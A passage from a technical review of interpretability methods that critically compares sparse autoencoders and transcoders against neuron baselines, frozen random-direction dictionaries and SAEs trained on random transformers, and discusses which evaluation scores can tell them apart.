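Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only roughly doubled the number of stable latents, which leveled off near 20,480, the number of units the neurons provide. Most stable latents were neuron features, except in the largest dictionary, where slightly under half were.

The counts above are for TopK transcoders, and the pattern is different in JumpReLU transcoders, where each latent has its own learned threshold. There, about 67,000 of 262,000 latents appeared in both runs, but only 13,000 were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain the other stable latents, which make up at least 80% of the total that appeared in both runs. These latents are the best candidates for structure that a learned dictionary captures but single neurons don't. They are also evidence against the paper's broader claim that only neuron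 features correspond stably to something in the layer.

The paper also examines a known mechanism, addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which earlier work had traced to 28 neurons in one layer. Setting those neurons to zero cut the model's accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. A public transcoder had 87 latents that wrote to the same directions, 63 of them closely matched to neurons. Deleting all 87 cut accuracy to 30.6%. Deleting only the 63 cut it to 75.2%, and deleting only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, so the paper regards those 24 as artifacts of training. However, deleting all 87 did far more damage than deleting the 63 alone, so the 24 may contribute nothing while the others are present but serve as a partial backup when they are gone.

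### Where learned dictionaries do better

Learned dictionaries have their clearest advantage on very specific patterns. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common word pairs, such as "public health", in the first six layers. The negative examples included "health" without "public" before it and "public" with another word after it, so recognizing only one of the words was not enough. In Gemma 3 4B, the best single latent scored between 0.96 and 0.99 depending on the layer, and the best single neuron scored between 0.85 and 0.89. With eight neurons, the score rose to 0.98 or more.

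The high scores for neurons were misleading. The passage that most activated the best transcoder latent for a pair contained that pair in 75.6% of cases. For the best neuron, the figure was 0.0%. A neuron can be somewhat more active on "public health" than on "mental health" while being most active on something unrelated. Several neurons together can then separate the examples even though none of them is about the pair.

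This advantage varies with how the transcoder is trained. In Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% for a transcoder trained so that its first latents also work well on their own, 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder with similar probing scores, and 0.6% for neurons. The network itself may also not treat these pairs as units. A lookup table of common pairs would score 100% without any study of the network, and SAEs are known to memorize such pairs because they are frequent. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they are unsure how far the original model represents these features.

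Neurons are also less readable than transcoder latents at ordinary levels of activation. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 saw ten passages that activated one unit and ten that activated another, and had to decide which unit another passage belonged to. Neurons did about as well as latents when all the passages came from the units' strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from across the whole range. The human ratings of 2023, which strongly favored latents, had also drawn examples from across the range. The two results are compatible if a neuron tends to have one dominant meaning at its strongest activations and several others at weaker ones.

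A transcoder can help with an ambiguous neuron, such as one in Gemma 3 4B that is active on both "red" and "transparent". When the model translated the Russian word for "red", this neuron was active along with one that responds to colors in general and one that responds to similar-sounding words such as "ted". A TopK transcoder had latents whose strongest activations were all on "red". One latent's decoder direction was approximately a weighted sum of four neurons' output directions, with a cosine of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron. The transcoder had combined several ambiguous neurons into a cleaner unit. This is only one example, and the public Gemma Scope transcoder kept the original ambiguity.

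In Gemma 3 4B, neuron features account for almost none of the activations in the earliest layers and more than half from about the middle onward. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that early layers mix properties more heavily than later ones. A dictionary that clearly outperforms neurons in layer 2 may therefore barely improve on them in layer 22, and an average over all layers would hide the difference.

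With 10 to 100 units per token, whole circuits built from Gemma Scope transcoders were more complete than those built from neurons, but circuits built from TopK transcoders were not. This suggests that the result from Arora and colleagues may not extend to every dictionary and prompt, though it doesn't contradict them, since they compared neurons with SAEs and tested subject-verb agreement.

### Small groups of neurons

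The "red" example suggests an intermediate baseline, with parts that are small groups of neurons. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, found such groups by factorizing a matrix of MLP activations:

A ≈ Z Y

Each column of A holds one token's activations, each column of Z describes a group of neurons, and Y records how strongly each group contributes to each token. The entries of Y can't be negative, so groups can only add to one another. The method sets all but the largest entries in each column of Z to zero, which keeps the groups small.

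With 100 groups per layer, the method was about as good as public SAEs at separating sentences that express a described concept from neutral ones, and better than SAEs trained on the same activations with the same number of latents. It also beat the public SAEs at steering, where researchers amplify a unit while the model writes and check whether the text moves toward the concept. Up to 400 groups can't describe a layer as fully as a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents, but the results show that the neurons' axes can't be ruled out as a starting point just because individual neurons do worse than an SAE.

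### What a claim to beat neurons has to show

The baseline should be MLP activations, split by sign and thresholded. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend keeping about 64 per token. Every score should come from the same version of the baseline, and descriptions should be tested across the whole range of activations as well as on the highest ones.

Equal L0 is again not enough to test the claim that the dictionary gives a shorter description. Naming 64 active latents out of 262,144 takes about 856 bits, while naming 64 out of 20,480 signed neurons takes about 620. If each value takes another 8 bits, the bits needed for 64 latents could encode 78 neurons. The neurons' directions are also already in the model, whereas the dictionary adds more than a billion weights. Neurons still leave more variance unexplained, so the transcoder could have the shorter code once the error is included. Both errors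 are easy to measure.

For mixture-of-experts models, the margin is smaller still. These models split each MLP layer into many small networks and run only a few of them on each token, so they have far more neurons. One layer of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons. A transcoder with 262,144 latents could give almost every neuron two latents, one per sign, but would then have none left. The transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained on such a layer had latents matching only about a quarter of the neurons. They advise against using transcoders on such models unless the dictionary is at least four times as wide as the layer.

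A claim about which parts the network uses needs the same attribution method and the same fine-tuning for both the dictionary and the raw neurons. The claim should also hold after latents that copy neurons are removed, since those latents can't show an advantage over neurons. The remaining latents would have to affect the model's behavior and reappear when the dictionary is retrained.

In the TopK transcoders, many of the remaining latents had barely learned a direction. Their encoder directions had a median cosine of 0.48 with their random starting values, compared with about 0 for neuron features. When Shabalin and Piotrowski instead started the encoders at neuron directions, the share of latents with a cosine above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%. Yet with 32 active latents, unexplained variance rose only from 0.195 to 0.209, and the KL divergence fell from 1.29 to 1.16. Very different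 sets of directions can therefore perform about equally well, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that either set is the one the network uses.

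## Dictionaries with random directions

If very different sets of directions perform about equally well, perhaps the directions don't need to be learned. Random directions scored poorly in the 2023 comparison, but the rest of the dictionary was untrained there too. Korznikov and colleagues built stronger baselines, called frozen dictionaries here, by holding one set of an SAE's weights at or near its random starting values and training everything else as usual.

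| Baseline | What is random | What training can change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | The direction each latent adds to the reconstruction | When each latent is active, and how strongly |
| Frozen encoder | The direction that determines when each latent is active | The activation threshold and the decoder direction |
| Soft-frozen decoder | The starting point of each decoder direction | The encoder, and the decoder direction as long as its cosine with its start is at least 0.8 |

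After each training step for the soft-frozen decoder, the program moves any direction that has turned past the limit back to it.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and others used layer 19 of the same model and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. Every dictionary had 32 latents per dimension (73,728 for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama) and was trained on 500 million tokens of web text. The fully trained SAE and its baselines used the same data order and settings. Most results are for JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs. BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so L0 is fixed on average but varies from token to token.

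The random directions are either isotropic, meaning equally likely to point anywhere, or covariance-matched. Covariance-matched directions are drawn from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations, estimated from 100,000 tokens, and then scaled to length 1. If activations had two coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, most covariance-matched directions would lie close to the first axis. Covariance matching makes a frozen decoder a stricter baseline, because a trained SAE can't beat it just by learning where the variance is. It makes a frozen encoder much worse, probably because many latents then respond to the same few high-variance directions. The paper's main comparisons use covariance-matched directions for the frozen decoder and isotropic ones for the other two baselines.

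### Results on Gemma-2-2B

The table gives scores for BatchTopK dictionaries at layer 12 with an L0 of 160, averaged over three training runs. The last row gives the score of a method that has learned nothing.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
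| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen decoder, isotropic | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder, isotropic | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Floor | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 0.5 |

According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match fully trained SAEs on probing (0.69 against 0.72) and on RAVEL, a test of causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). These two scores come from different baselines, and no baseline in the table matches the trained SAE on every measure. The covariance-matched frozen decoder scores 0.69 on probing but only 0.554 on RAVEL, while the soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 on RAVEL but only 0.659 on probing.

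The comparison with the trained SAE also depends on each metric's floor. In probing with one latent, the covariance-matched frozen decoder keeps 87% of the trained SAE's lead over chance. On RAVEL, it scores 0.554, hardly better than an edit that does nothing, and keeps only about a quarter of the trained SAE's lead over that floor.

Probing also tests only the encoder, which determines when a latent is active and how strongly, and doesn't use the decoder directions. A dictionary with a frozen decoder still has a fully trained encoder, so its good probing score is weak evidence that random directions are as good as learned ones. The dictionary with a frozen encoder is the better baseline here, and its score of 0.638 is about what the raw coordinates of the residual stream achieved at this layer.

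The same applies to autointerpretability. Korznikov and colleagues ran a detection test with GPT-4o-mini on 200 latents per dictionary. Half of the test passages activate the latent, so guessing scores 0.5. The fully trained BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen decoder 0.88, in a single run. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

So autointerpretability distinguishes learned activation patterns from random ones, but it can't show that the decoder directions are right, because it doesn't use them. The 30% is still surprisingly high for random patterns. At this sparsity the average latent is active on about 0.2% of tokens, and the tokens furthest along a random direction may often share something that a language model can describe.

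RAVEL and explained variance depend on both the encoder and the decoder, and the frozen decoder scores much worse on these metrics. The gap in explained variance is also larger than it looks, because closing it would take well over a thousand extra bits per token, as calculated earlier.

A smaller check on CLIP, a vision model, compared trained SAEs from four layers with random, untrained SAEs by looking at the images that activate a sample of rarely active latents. In two layers, some of the trained latents showed clearer concepts. In the other two, many trained latents were ambiguous, and the difference from the random SAEs was not always sharp.

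### How much variance random directions explain without training

A rough calculation shows that random directions can explain 43% of the variance with almost no learning. In 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between any mean-subtracted activation vector and a random direction is typically about 1/48, or 0.02. But among 73,728 random directions, the best 160 all have cosines above about 0.059, and the squares of those cosines add up to about S = 0.69.

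Now add up the 160 directions, each multiplied by its cosine. The sum has length S along the activation vector. Since the directions are otherwise unrelated, it has a length of about √S at right angles to it. With the best overall scaling, the share of the variance explained is

S² / (S² + S) = S / (1 + S)

which is about 0.41. Nothing in this procedure depends on the data except the mean. The encoder can simply be a copy of the random decoder, with one scale factor for all latents.

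For Llama, with 4,096 dimensions and 131,072 latents, the same calculation gives 0.30. The trained versions with isotropic frozen decoders explained 0.430 of the variance at layer 12 of Gemma and 0.268 in Llama, so training the encoder seems to have added little to their reconstructions. The result is mostly due to having many directions to choose from.

So we know roughly where the isotropic frozen decoder's score comes from, which makes that decoder a clean baseline. The soft-frozen decoder's 0.785 needs another explanation, because directions fixed at their starting values explain only about half as much.

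### How far a soft-frozen direction can turn

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen decoder can't have learned the network's features either. To line up exactly with a given feature, a decoder direction has to start within a cosine of 0.8 of it. For one random direction in n dimensions, the chance of this is at most

exp(−n × 0.8² / 2)

which is about 6 × 10⁻³²¹ for n = 2,304. With 73,728 directions, the chance that any of them starts close enough is still below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the strong scores must come from combining nearly fixed random directions through "vanishingly small adjustments".

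The bound is correct, but it only rules out exact alignment. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. If a feature f is perpendicular to the starting direction d₀, then the direction

d = 0.8 d₀ + 0.6 f

is allowed, and its cosine with f is 0.6. The standard deviation of a random cosine is 1/48, so this is about 29 standard deviations above chance. The best of the 73,728 starting directions already has a cosine of about 0.09 with f, and by turning toward f it can reach 0.67.

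Several partly aligned latents can also match f more closely together than any of them can alone. If four latents with unrelated starting directions all turn toward f and are equally active at the same time, their random parts partly cancel, and their sum has a cosine of 0.83 with f. The encoder is unrestricted, so it can learn to activate each of these latents exactly when f is present. RAVEL lets the researcher edit many latents at once, which would suit such a dictionary better than probing with one latent would. The soft-frozen decoder's scores fit this pattern.

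The paper also varies the limit. The table adds the isotropic frozen decoder and the fully trained SAE as the two extremes.

| Required cosine with the start | Highest possible cosine with a perpendicular feature | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
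| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Korznikov and colleagues point out that probing and RAVEL scores hardly change across the three middle rows as the limit tightens. But adding the first row to the comparison shows that letting the directions turn by just 18 degrees closes 62% of the gap in explained variance between the frozen and the fully trained decoder, and 75% of the gap on RAVEL. Small turns evidently have a large effect, so the soft-frozen decoder is better described as a dictionary with restricted learning than as a random one.

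A dictionary in which no single direction can come close to an arbitrary feature can still match a fully trained SAE on RAVEL and nearly match it on autointerpretability. A high score on either therefore doesn't establish that individual decoder directions are ones the network itself uses.

### The lazy-training hypothesis

The soft-frozen decoder was meant to test whether SAEs train lazily, meaning that they fit their data while their weights barely move from their random starting values. Korznikov and colleagues suspected this after watching a JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of training, it explained 0.80 of the variance, against 0.86 at the end, and most decoder directions were still close to where they had started. After 10%, it explained 0.82, and the cosines between the decoder directions and their starting directions were concentrated near 0.8.

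A cosine of 0.8 is already a turn of 37 degrees. A JumpReLU SAE with the same L0 and a frozen isotropic decoder explained only 0.457 of the variance. Most of the difference in explained variance between 0.457 and 0.80 must therefore come from decoder movement that is negligible under the hypothesis. Korznikov and colleagues present the mechanism only as a hypothesis.

An early plateau in the loss is also poor evidence that the directions have stopped changing. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic and compared the decoders from different training runs. The reconstruction loss leveled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when the decoders agreed with each other no better than random dictionaries would. Their agreement then kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, until the average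 best cosine between two runs was 0.73, 2.44 times the value for random directions. In a layer of Pythia-410M, long enough training raised agreement to 4.3 to 4.7 times the random value.

These results support one half of the argument, since the loss can be low long before the directions are reproducible. They count against the other half, because the directions were still being learned after the loss had stopped reflecting it. How far this applies to the Gemma SAEs depends on how long they were trained in comparison. Some directions do stay partly random to the end of training, as many of the transcoder latents in the previous section did.

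### Which gaps are reliable

For each score, Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 statistical tests of whether the fully trained SAE does better than a frozen one. The tests cover five frozen variants, two architectures and three layers, with three training runs each. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 tests on explained variance, 21 on probing with one latent, and 20 on RAVEL.

Of the ten RAVEL comparisons without a significant difference, six are the soft-frozen decoders, one for each architecture and layer, and the other four all come from JumpReLU SAEs at layer 19 of Gemma. At that layer even the fully trained SAE scored only 0.511, about the same as an edit that does nothing, so a baseline could match it without performing well. The two trained SAEs for Llama scored only slightly higher, at 0.533 and 0.527. Only layer 12 of Gemma left much room for a difference, and there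 the trained SAE was significantly better than all eight strictly frozen dictionaries.

One of the 21 significant results on probing should probably not count. In Llama, the JumpReLU SAE with a covariance-matched frozen decoder explained exactly 0% of the variance and scored exactly 50% on probing, which looks like a failed training run rather than a fair test of random directions.

On the other side, a difference that isn't significant is not the same as a match. At layer 19 of Gemma, the BatchTopK SAE scored 0.806 on probing and its soft-frozen version 0.758. The difference of 0.048 isn't significant because scores varied by 0.03 to 0.04 between runs, and three runs are too few to settle the question. To show that two dictionaries perform equally well, the researchers would have to choose a margin in advance and show that the difference is smaller. (Some of the variation is noise in the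 measurement itself, which a later section takes up.)

Frozen dictionaries also fall further behind when the probe uses more latents. At layer 12, the gap between the trained BatchTopK SAE and the best frozen one grows from 0.029 with one latent to 0.052 with five. Korznikov and colleagues use the five-latent test to answer the objection that several SAE latents might jointly represent one concept. They consider the gaps of 3% to 8% across layers and models too small to support that idea. The gap looks larger when compared by error rate, since the best frozen dictionary at layer 12 misclassified 20.3% of examples and the trained SAE 15.1%.

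### Recovering known features

All these scores are indirect, because nobody has a list of Gemma's features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also generated artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation vector as a sum of about 20 of them, with slightly varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data. They measured recovery by each true feature's highest cosine similarity with any decoder direction.

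In the first version of the test, every feature was equally common. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (whose first latents also have to reconstruct the activations on their own) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

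In the second version, some features were thousands of times more common than others, as is probably the case in real networks. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

Counting every feature equally makes these results look worse than they are. If the recovered features were exactly the most common ones, 7% to 9% of features would account for about 50% to 59% of all activations, and TopK's 43% would account for about 99%. But the comparison between architectures is evidence against explained variance as a measure, because explained variance was about the same for an SAE that had found the directions behind nearly all the activity and for three that had missed a large part of them.

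It is less clear whether real SAEs fail in the same way. The researchers argue that a more realistic test would only be more difficult, since real features are also correlated. In one respect, though, their test is probably harder than the real problem. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, the overlap between directions gives each inactive feature a false activation, randomly positive or negative, of about √(20/100), or 0.45, of normal strength. About 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would look stronger than a typical active one, which is twice the number that really are active. Interference is much weaker with 160 random directions active in 2,304 dimensions, even though the number of features per dimension is the same. In that case, about 5 of the 73,568 inactive features would look stronger than a typical active one.

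A second synthetic test, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), has less interference and more realistic structure. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and many belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four architectures on it with 20 and with 100 active latents.

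| Architecture | Explained variance (20 / 100 active) | Average best cosine with true features (20 / 100 active) |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 / 0.947 | 0.644 / 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 / 0.889 | 0.441 / 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 / 0.891 | 0.322 / 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 / 0.840 | 0.309 / 0.375 |

They regard this as confirming their result, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who created the benchmark, got a different ranking. Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best among the architectures they tried, which did not include TopK. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained SAEs of five kinds, including the three that did badly here, reached an average cosine similarity of 0.56 to 0.79 with the true features.

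The poor recovery in the table may be partly due to differences in settings and scoring. The creators trained SAEs with between 15 and 45 active latents, a range that includes the true value of 34, whereas neither 20 nor 100 is close to it. They also used dictionaries with 4,096 latents and averaged over one matched feature per latent, so most of the rare features didn't count toward the score.

Both teams agree that good reconstruction does not reliably indicate good recovery. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the clearest case in matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. These SAEs had the best explained variance but recovered features poorly. When the researchers represented the features in fewer dimensions, explained variance rose and recovery worsened, apparently because the SAEs used chance overlaps between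 features to improve reconstruction.

The synthetic data also show that probing scores can contain real information about a dictionary. Across the SAEs in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, accuracy with a single latent rose with the match to the true features, with a rank correlation of 0.70 for features that the dictionary was large enough to cover. With 16 latents, however, nearly every SAE was more than 99% accurate on these features, even though the SAEs' directions varied widely in quality, so the score did little to separate good dictionaries from mediocre ones.

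One inference in the frozen-dictionary paper is doubtful for this reason. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's superior recovery was an artifact of the simplified synthetic data, because on Gemma, frozen versions of the TopK SAE were about as competitive as frozen versions of the others. But they also argue that the scores used on Gemma don't measure whether an SAE has recovered the true features. If that is right, TopK could have recovered many more of Gemma's features than the other architectures without the scores reflecting it.

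### Scores that random directions fail

In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. They are more cautious in the revised version, where they describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend the frozen dictionaries as a routine check for new architectures.

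The evidence better supports the narrower claim, which can be answered by finding scores on which random directions do badly. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested one such score on two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained several SAEs on the same layer from different random starting weights and paired each latent in one SAE with the latent in another whose decoder direction was closest to its own. Li then removed one latent's contribution from the layer, ran the rest of the model, and separately did the same with its partner. A pair passes if the two changes in the model's output differ by at most half the size of the first change.

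Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the width of the dictionary. When the second SAE had a frozen random decoder, none of 3,200 possible pairs passed in any setting. Those SAEs could still reconstruct their inputs to some extent. At layer 11 of SigLIP, they left 14.0% of the variance unexplained, compared with 9.6% for trained SAEs, but they used 929 active latents instead of 223.

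Geometry makes the zero almost inevitable. At the layer where the latent is removed, the squared difference between the two contributions, as a share of the first contribution's squared size, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where r is the ratio of the two latents' overall strengths, c is the cosine between their directions, and ρ measures how well their activations agree across the image. Even with the best possible r, this can't fall below 1 − (cρ)², so a difference of at most 0.25 requires cρ to be at least 0.87. The best of 6,144 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.13 with a given trained direction. A soft-frozen decoder on Gemma, with cosines up to about 0.67, would fall short as well. (Li's pass mark applies to the model's output, where the numbers can differ somewhat, but a rule based on this formula predicted the outcome correctly for at least 98.7% of trained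 pairs on the first set of test images.)

Unlike probing or autointerpretability, this test requires more than a good encoder. Passing shows that two training runs produced latents with nearly the same effect on the model, which is some evidence that the latents reflect more than their starting weights. But a pattern could also recur because it is common in the training images, so passing doesn't prove that the network uses the latent as a unit.

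An older test measures control over a known behavior using very few latents. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) used GPT-2 small and sentences like the one about Alice and Bob, where the model has to predict who receives the snack. Earlier research had identified the properties that the model tracks, such as the names and their order, so the researchers could build a reference dictionary from labeled examples. To test sparse control, they edited just two latents and compared the effect with copying in activations from a sentence where the property differs. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), SAEs trained on sentences from this task came close to the reference dictionary, while SAEs trained on general text did worse, though the researchers had also tuned those less.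 A frozen decoder would probably do badly too, because random directions are unlikely to add up to the right one when only two latents can be edited. The test also requires knowing the relevant properties beforehand, and for most language model behaviors nobody knows them yet.

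## Dictionaries trained on randomly initialized transformers

A frozen dictionary can show that a score doesn't require learned directions, but it still describes a trained network. To test whether a score requires a trained network, researchers train an ordinary SAE on a transformer with random weights.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, at every layer of the smallest models and at every second or fourth layer of the two largest. Each SAE had 64 latents per dimension, with 32 active on each token. They trained each SAE on 100 million tokens of text.

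Heap and colleagues first titled their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The revised title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, makes a claim about scores instead of SAEs. The revised abstract is also more cautious, now reporting similar scores "in many settings". The evidence supports the narrower claim better, because the latents of trained and random networks differ in ways that the average scores don't reflect.

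### What each network preserves

There are several ways to make a network random, and they remove different things. The table lists the four versions that Heap and colleagues compared with the trained network. (A token's embedding is the vector that enters the first layer.)

| Network | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The architecture, with the random weights from which Pythia's training started | Everything that training changed, including the size of the weights |
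| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | The trained embeddings and unembedding, and the mean and variance of every other weight matrix | The arrangement of the weights within the layers |
| Fully re-randomized | The mean and variance of every weight matrix | The arrangement of all weights |
| Control | All the trained weights | The fixed vector for each token |

Training changes both the size and the arrangement of the weights, so comparing a trained network with its initial version mixes two effects. Re-randomizing removes the effect of size by drawing new weights from a Gaussian with the trained matrix's mean and variance. On the reconstruction measures, the re-randomized networks were closer to the trained network than the initial one was, most clearly in the total size of the latent activations in larger models.

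A re-randomized network can match the mean and variance of the trained network's weights and still differ from it in other ways. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix that stretches one direction 64-fold and sends all others to zero has the same average squared entry as a Gaussian matrix that stretches no direction more than about twofold. The re-randomized network may therefore spread the variance of its activations across directions quite differently from the trained one, which affects how easy the activations are to reconstruct.

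The control instead keeps the trained weights and replaces the token's embedding at every position with fresh Gaussian noise. The word "cat" then has a different vector each time it appears, so the activations cannot depend on the text. As expected, autointerpretability scores fell to chance.

### Autointerpretability and reconstruction

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B describe them, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. They report the AUROC, the probability that the judge rates a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1.

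At every model size, the curves for trained and random networks were much closer to each other than to the control's curve. Detection, which doesn't mark any words, gave similar results. For every network except the control, AUROC rose with model size.

The paper plots its average scores but doesn't list their values. It does list the scores of 16 randomly sampled latents from each version of Pythia-6.9B, two from each of eight layers. Each score in the table is an average over eight of these latents. The table also includes token entropy, which measures how many different tokens activate a latent.

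| Network | AUROC, layers 0–12 | AUROC, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Initial weights | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Fully re-randomized | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Over all 16 latents, the mean AUROC is 0.85 for the trained network, 0.84 to 0.87 for the three random networks, and 0.49 for the control. The trained network scores higher than the random ones in the earlier layers and lower in the later ones, and these differences roughly cancel in the average. This pattern is only suggestive, because most of the AUROC figures have standard errors of about 0.03 to 0.05, but it agrees with the paper's curves for this model, where the trained network's scores drop in later layers.

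Reconstruction scores were also broadly similar for trained and random networks. Explained variance was often far lower for the control. Its reconstruction errors tended to grow with depth, while those of the other networks shrank. The results were similar with a billion training tokens on two of the models, and with different widths and sparsities on Pythia-160M.

In one variation, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B with only 2 latents per dimension and 4 active on each token. These SAEs explained clearly less of the variance, but their autointerpretability scores stayed about the same. The average score therefore didn't reveal that an SAE reconstructed activations poorly, just as it didn't reveal that a network was untrained.

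Loss recovered is no use in this comparison, because a random network predicts badly with or without the SAE's reconstruction. The formula that Karvonen and colleagues use for SAEBench divides by the difference between the model's ordinary loss and its loss with zeros in place of the activations. In a random network that difference is close to zero, so tiny, meaningless changes in loss can produce almost any score. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, giving every token the same probability gives a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8. If the ordinary loss is 10.83 and the loss with zeros is 10.82, then a loss of 10.81 with the reconstruction gives a score of −1, and a loss of 10.84 gives a score of 2.

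### Wrong descriptions with high scores

Some latents have high scores even though their descriptions look wrong. In layer 16 of the fully re-randomized network, the examples for one latent all contain the fragment "cou", as in "couple" or the French "découvrir". Llama described this latent as polite expressions of gratitude, and the description scored 0.946. A latent active on "Ethel" and "Ethelwald" got a description about places or organizations where people gather, which scored 0.937. This also happens in the trained network, where one first-layer latent is active on "Kre", as in "Kreikas", but its description, which scored 0.961, is about words starting with "Re".

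Perhaps these latents are also active on other tokens, which the descriptions fit better. Another possible reason is that the judge sees several examples together. EleutherAI shows the judge five at a time in detection and describes fuzzing as similar. If three of the five examples have "cou" marked, the judge could pick them out by the repetition without using the description. This would favor latents that respond to a single token, which are common in random networks.

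### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues suspected that the random networks' latents were simpler, and used entropy to check. For each latent, they took its strongest examples and added up its activation on each token of the vocabulary. If p(t) is the share of the total that falls on token t, the entropy is

−Σ p(t) log p(t)

A latent that is active only on "vegetables" has an entropy of 0. A latent whose activation is split evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, and an even split among eight tokens gives 3 bits. The published entropies seem to be rescaled, because the control's latents respond to a wide variety of tokens but have entropies of only about 0.5.

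Although the trained and random networks had nearly the same AUROC, they differed clearly in entropy. Entropy rose with depth in the trained network but stayed low in the random ones, so an SAE on layer 28 of a random network still found mostly latents for one or a few tokens.

The two measures are more informative together. In the random networks, latents with higher entropy generally had worse descriptions. The trained network also had latents that responded to many tokens and were still easy to describe. One, with an entropy of 0.41 and an AUROC of 0.957, was active on numbers in addresses and similar identifiers. Another was active on the first part of celebrities' surnames, with an entropy of 0.64 and an AUROC of 0.900. Of the 16 listed latents from the trained network, nine have an entropy above 0.4, and three of those have an AUROC above 0.85. None of the 48 latents from random networks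 has an entropy above 0.4. The two that come closest, at 0.35 and 0.37, have AUROCs of only 0.62 and 0.66. (These cutoffs are chosen with the data in view, so they would need testing on a new sample.)

Heap and colleagues say that entropy isn't a direct measure of abstractness. The control has the highest average entropy, even though its latents mean nothing. A latent can also have a higher entropy because it responds to several unrelated words. One latent in the fully re-randomized network, described as a set of nouns including "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog", has an entropy of 0.152, compared with 0.057 for a latent for "you" in the trained network, whose description is about addressing or advising the reader.

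A latent with low entropy can also be sensitive to context. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the", each in a different kind of text. Each would have an entropy close to 0, and they would all look the same in a table of tokens. Entropy can therefore show that two sets of latents differ, but a low value doesn't prove that a latent depends only on the token.

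### The shuffled one-layer transformer

Bricken and colleagues had already tried a random network in 2023. They shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer transformer and trained an SAE on the shuffled network's MLP activations. The trained transformer did better than the shuffled one on some measures but not on others.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Predicting activations from a description, all latents | The shuffled network had the higher median |
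| The same, without single-token latents | The trained network scored higher |
| Human ratings | The trained network scored higher |
| Predicting which next tokens a latent makes more likely | Median of 0.74 for the trained network and 0.5 for the shuffled one |

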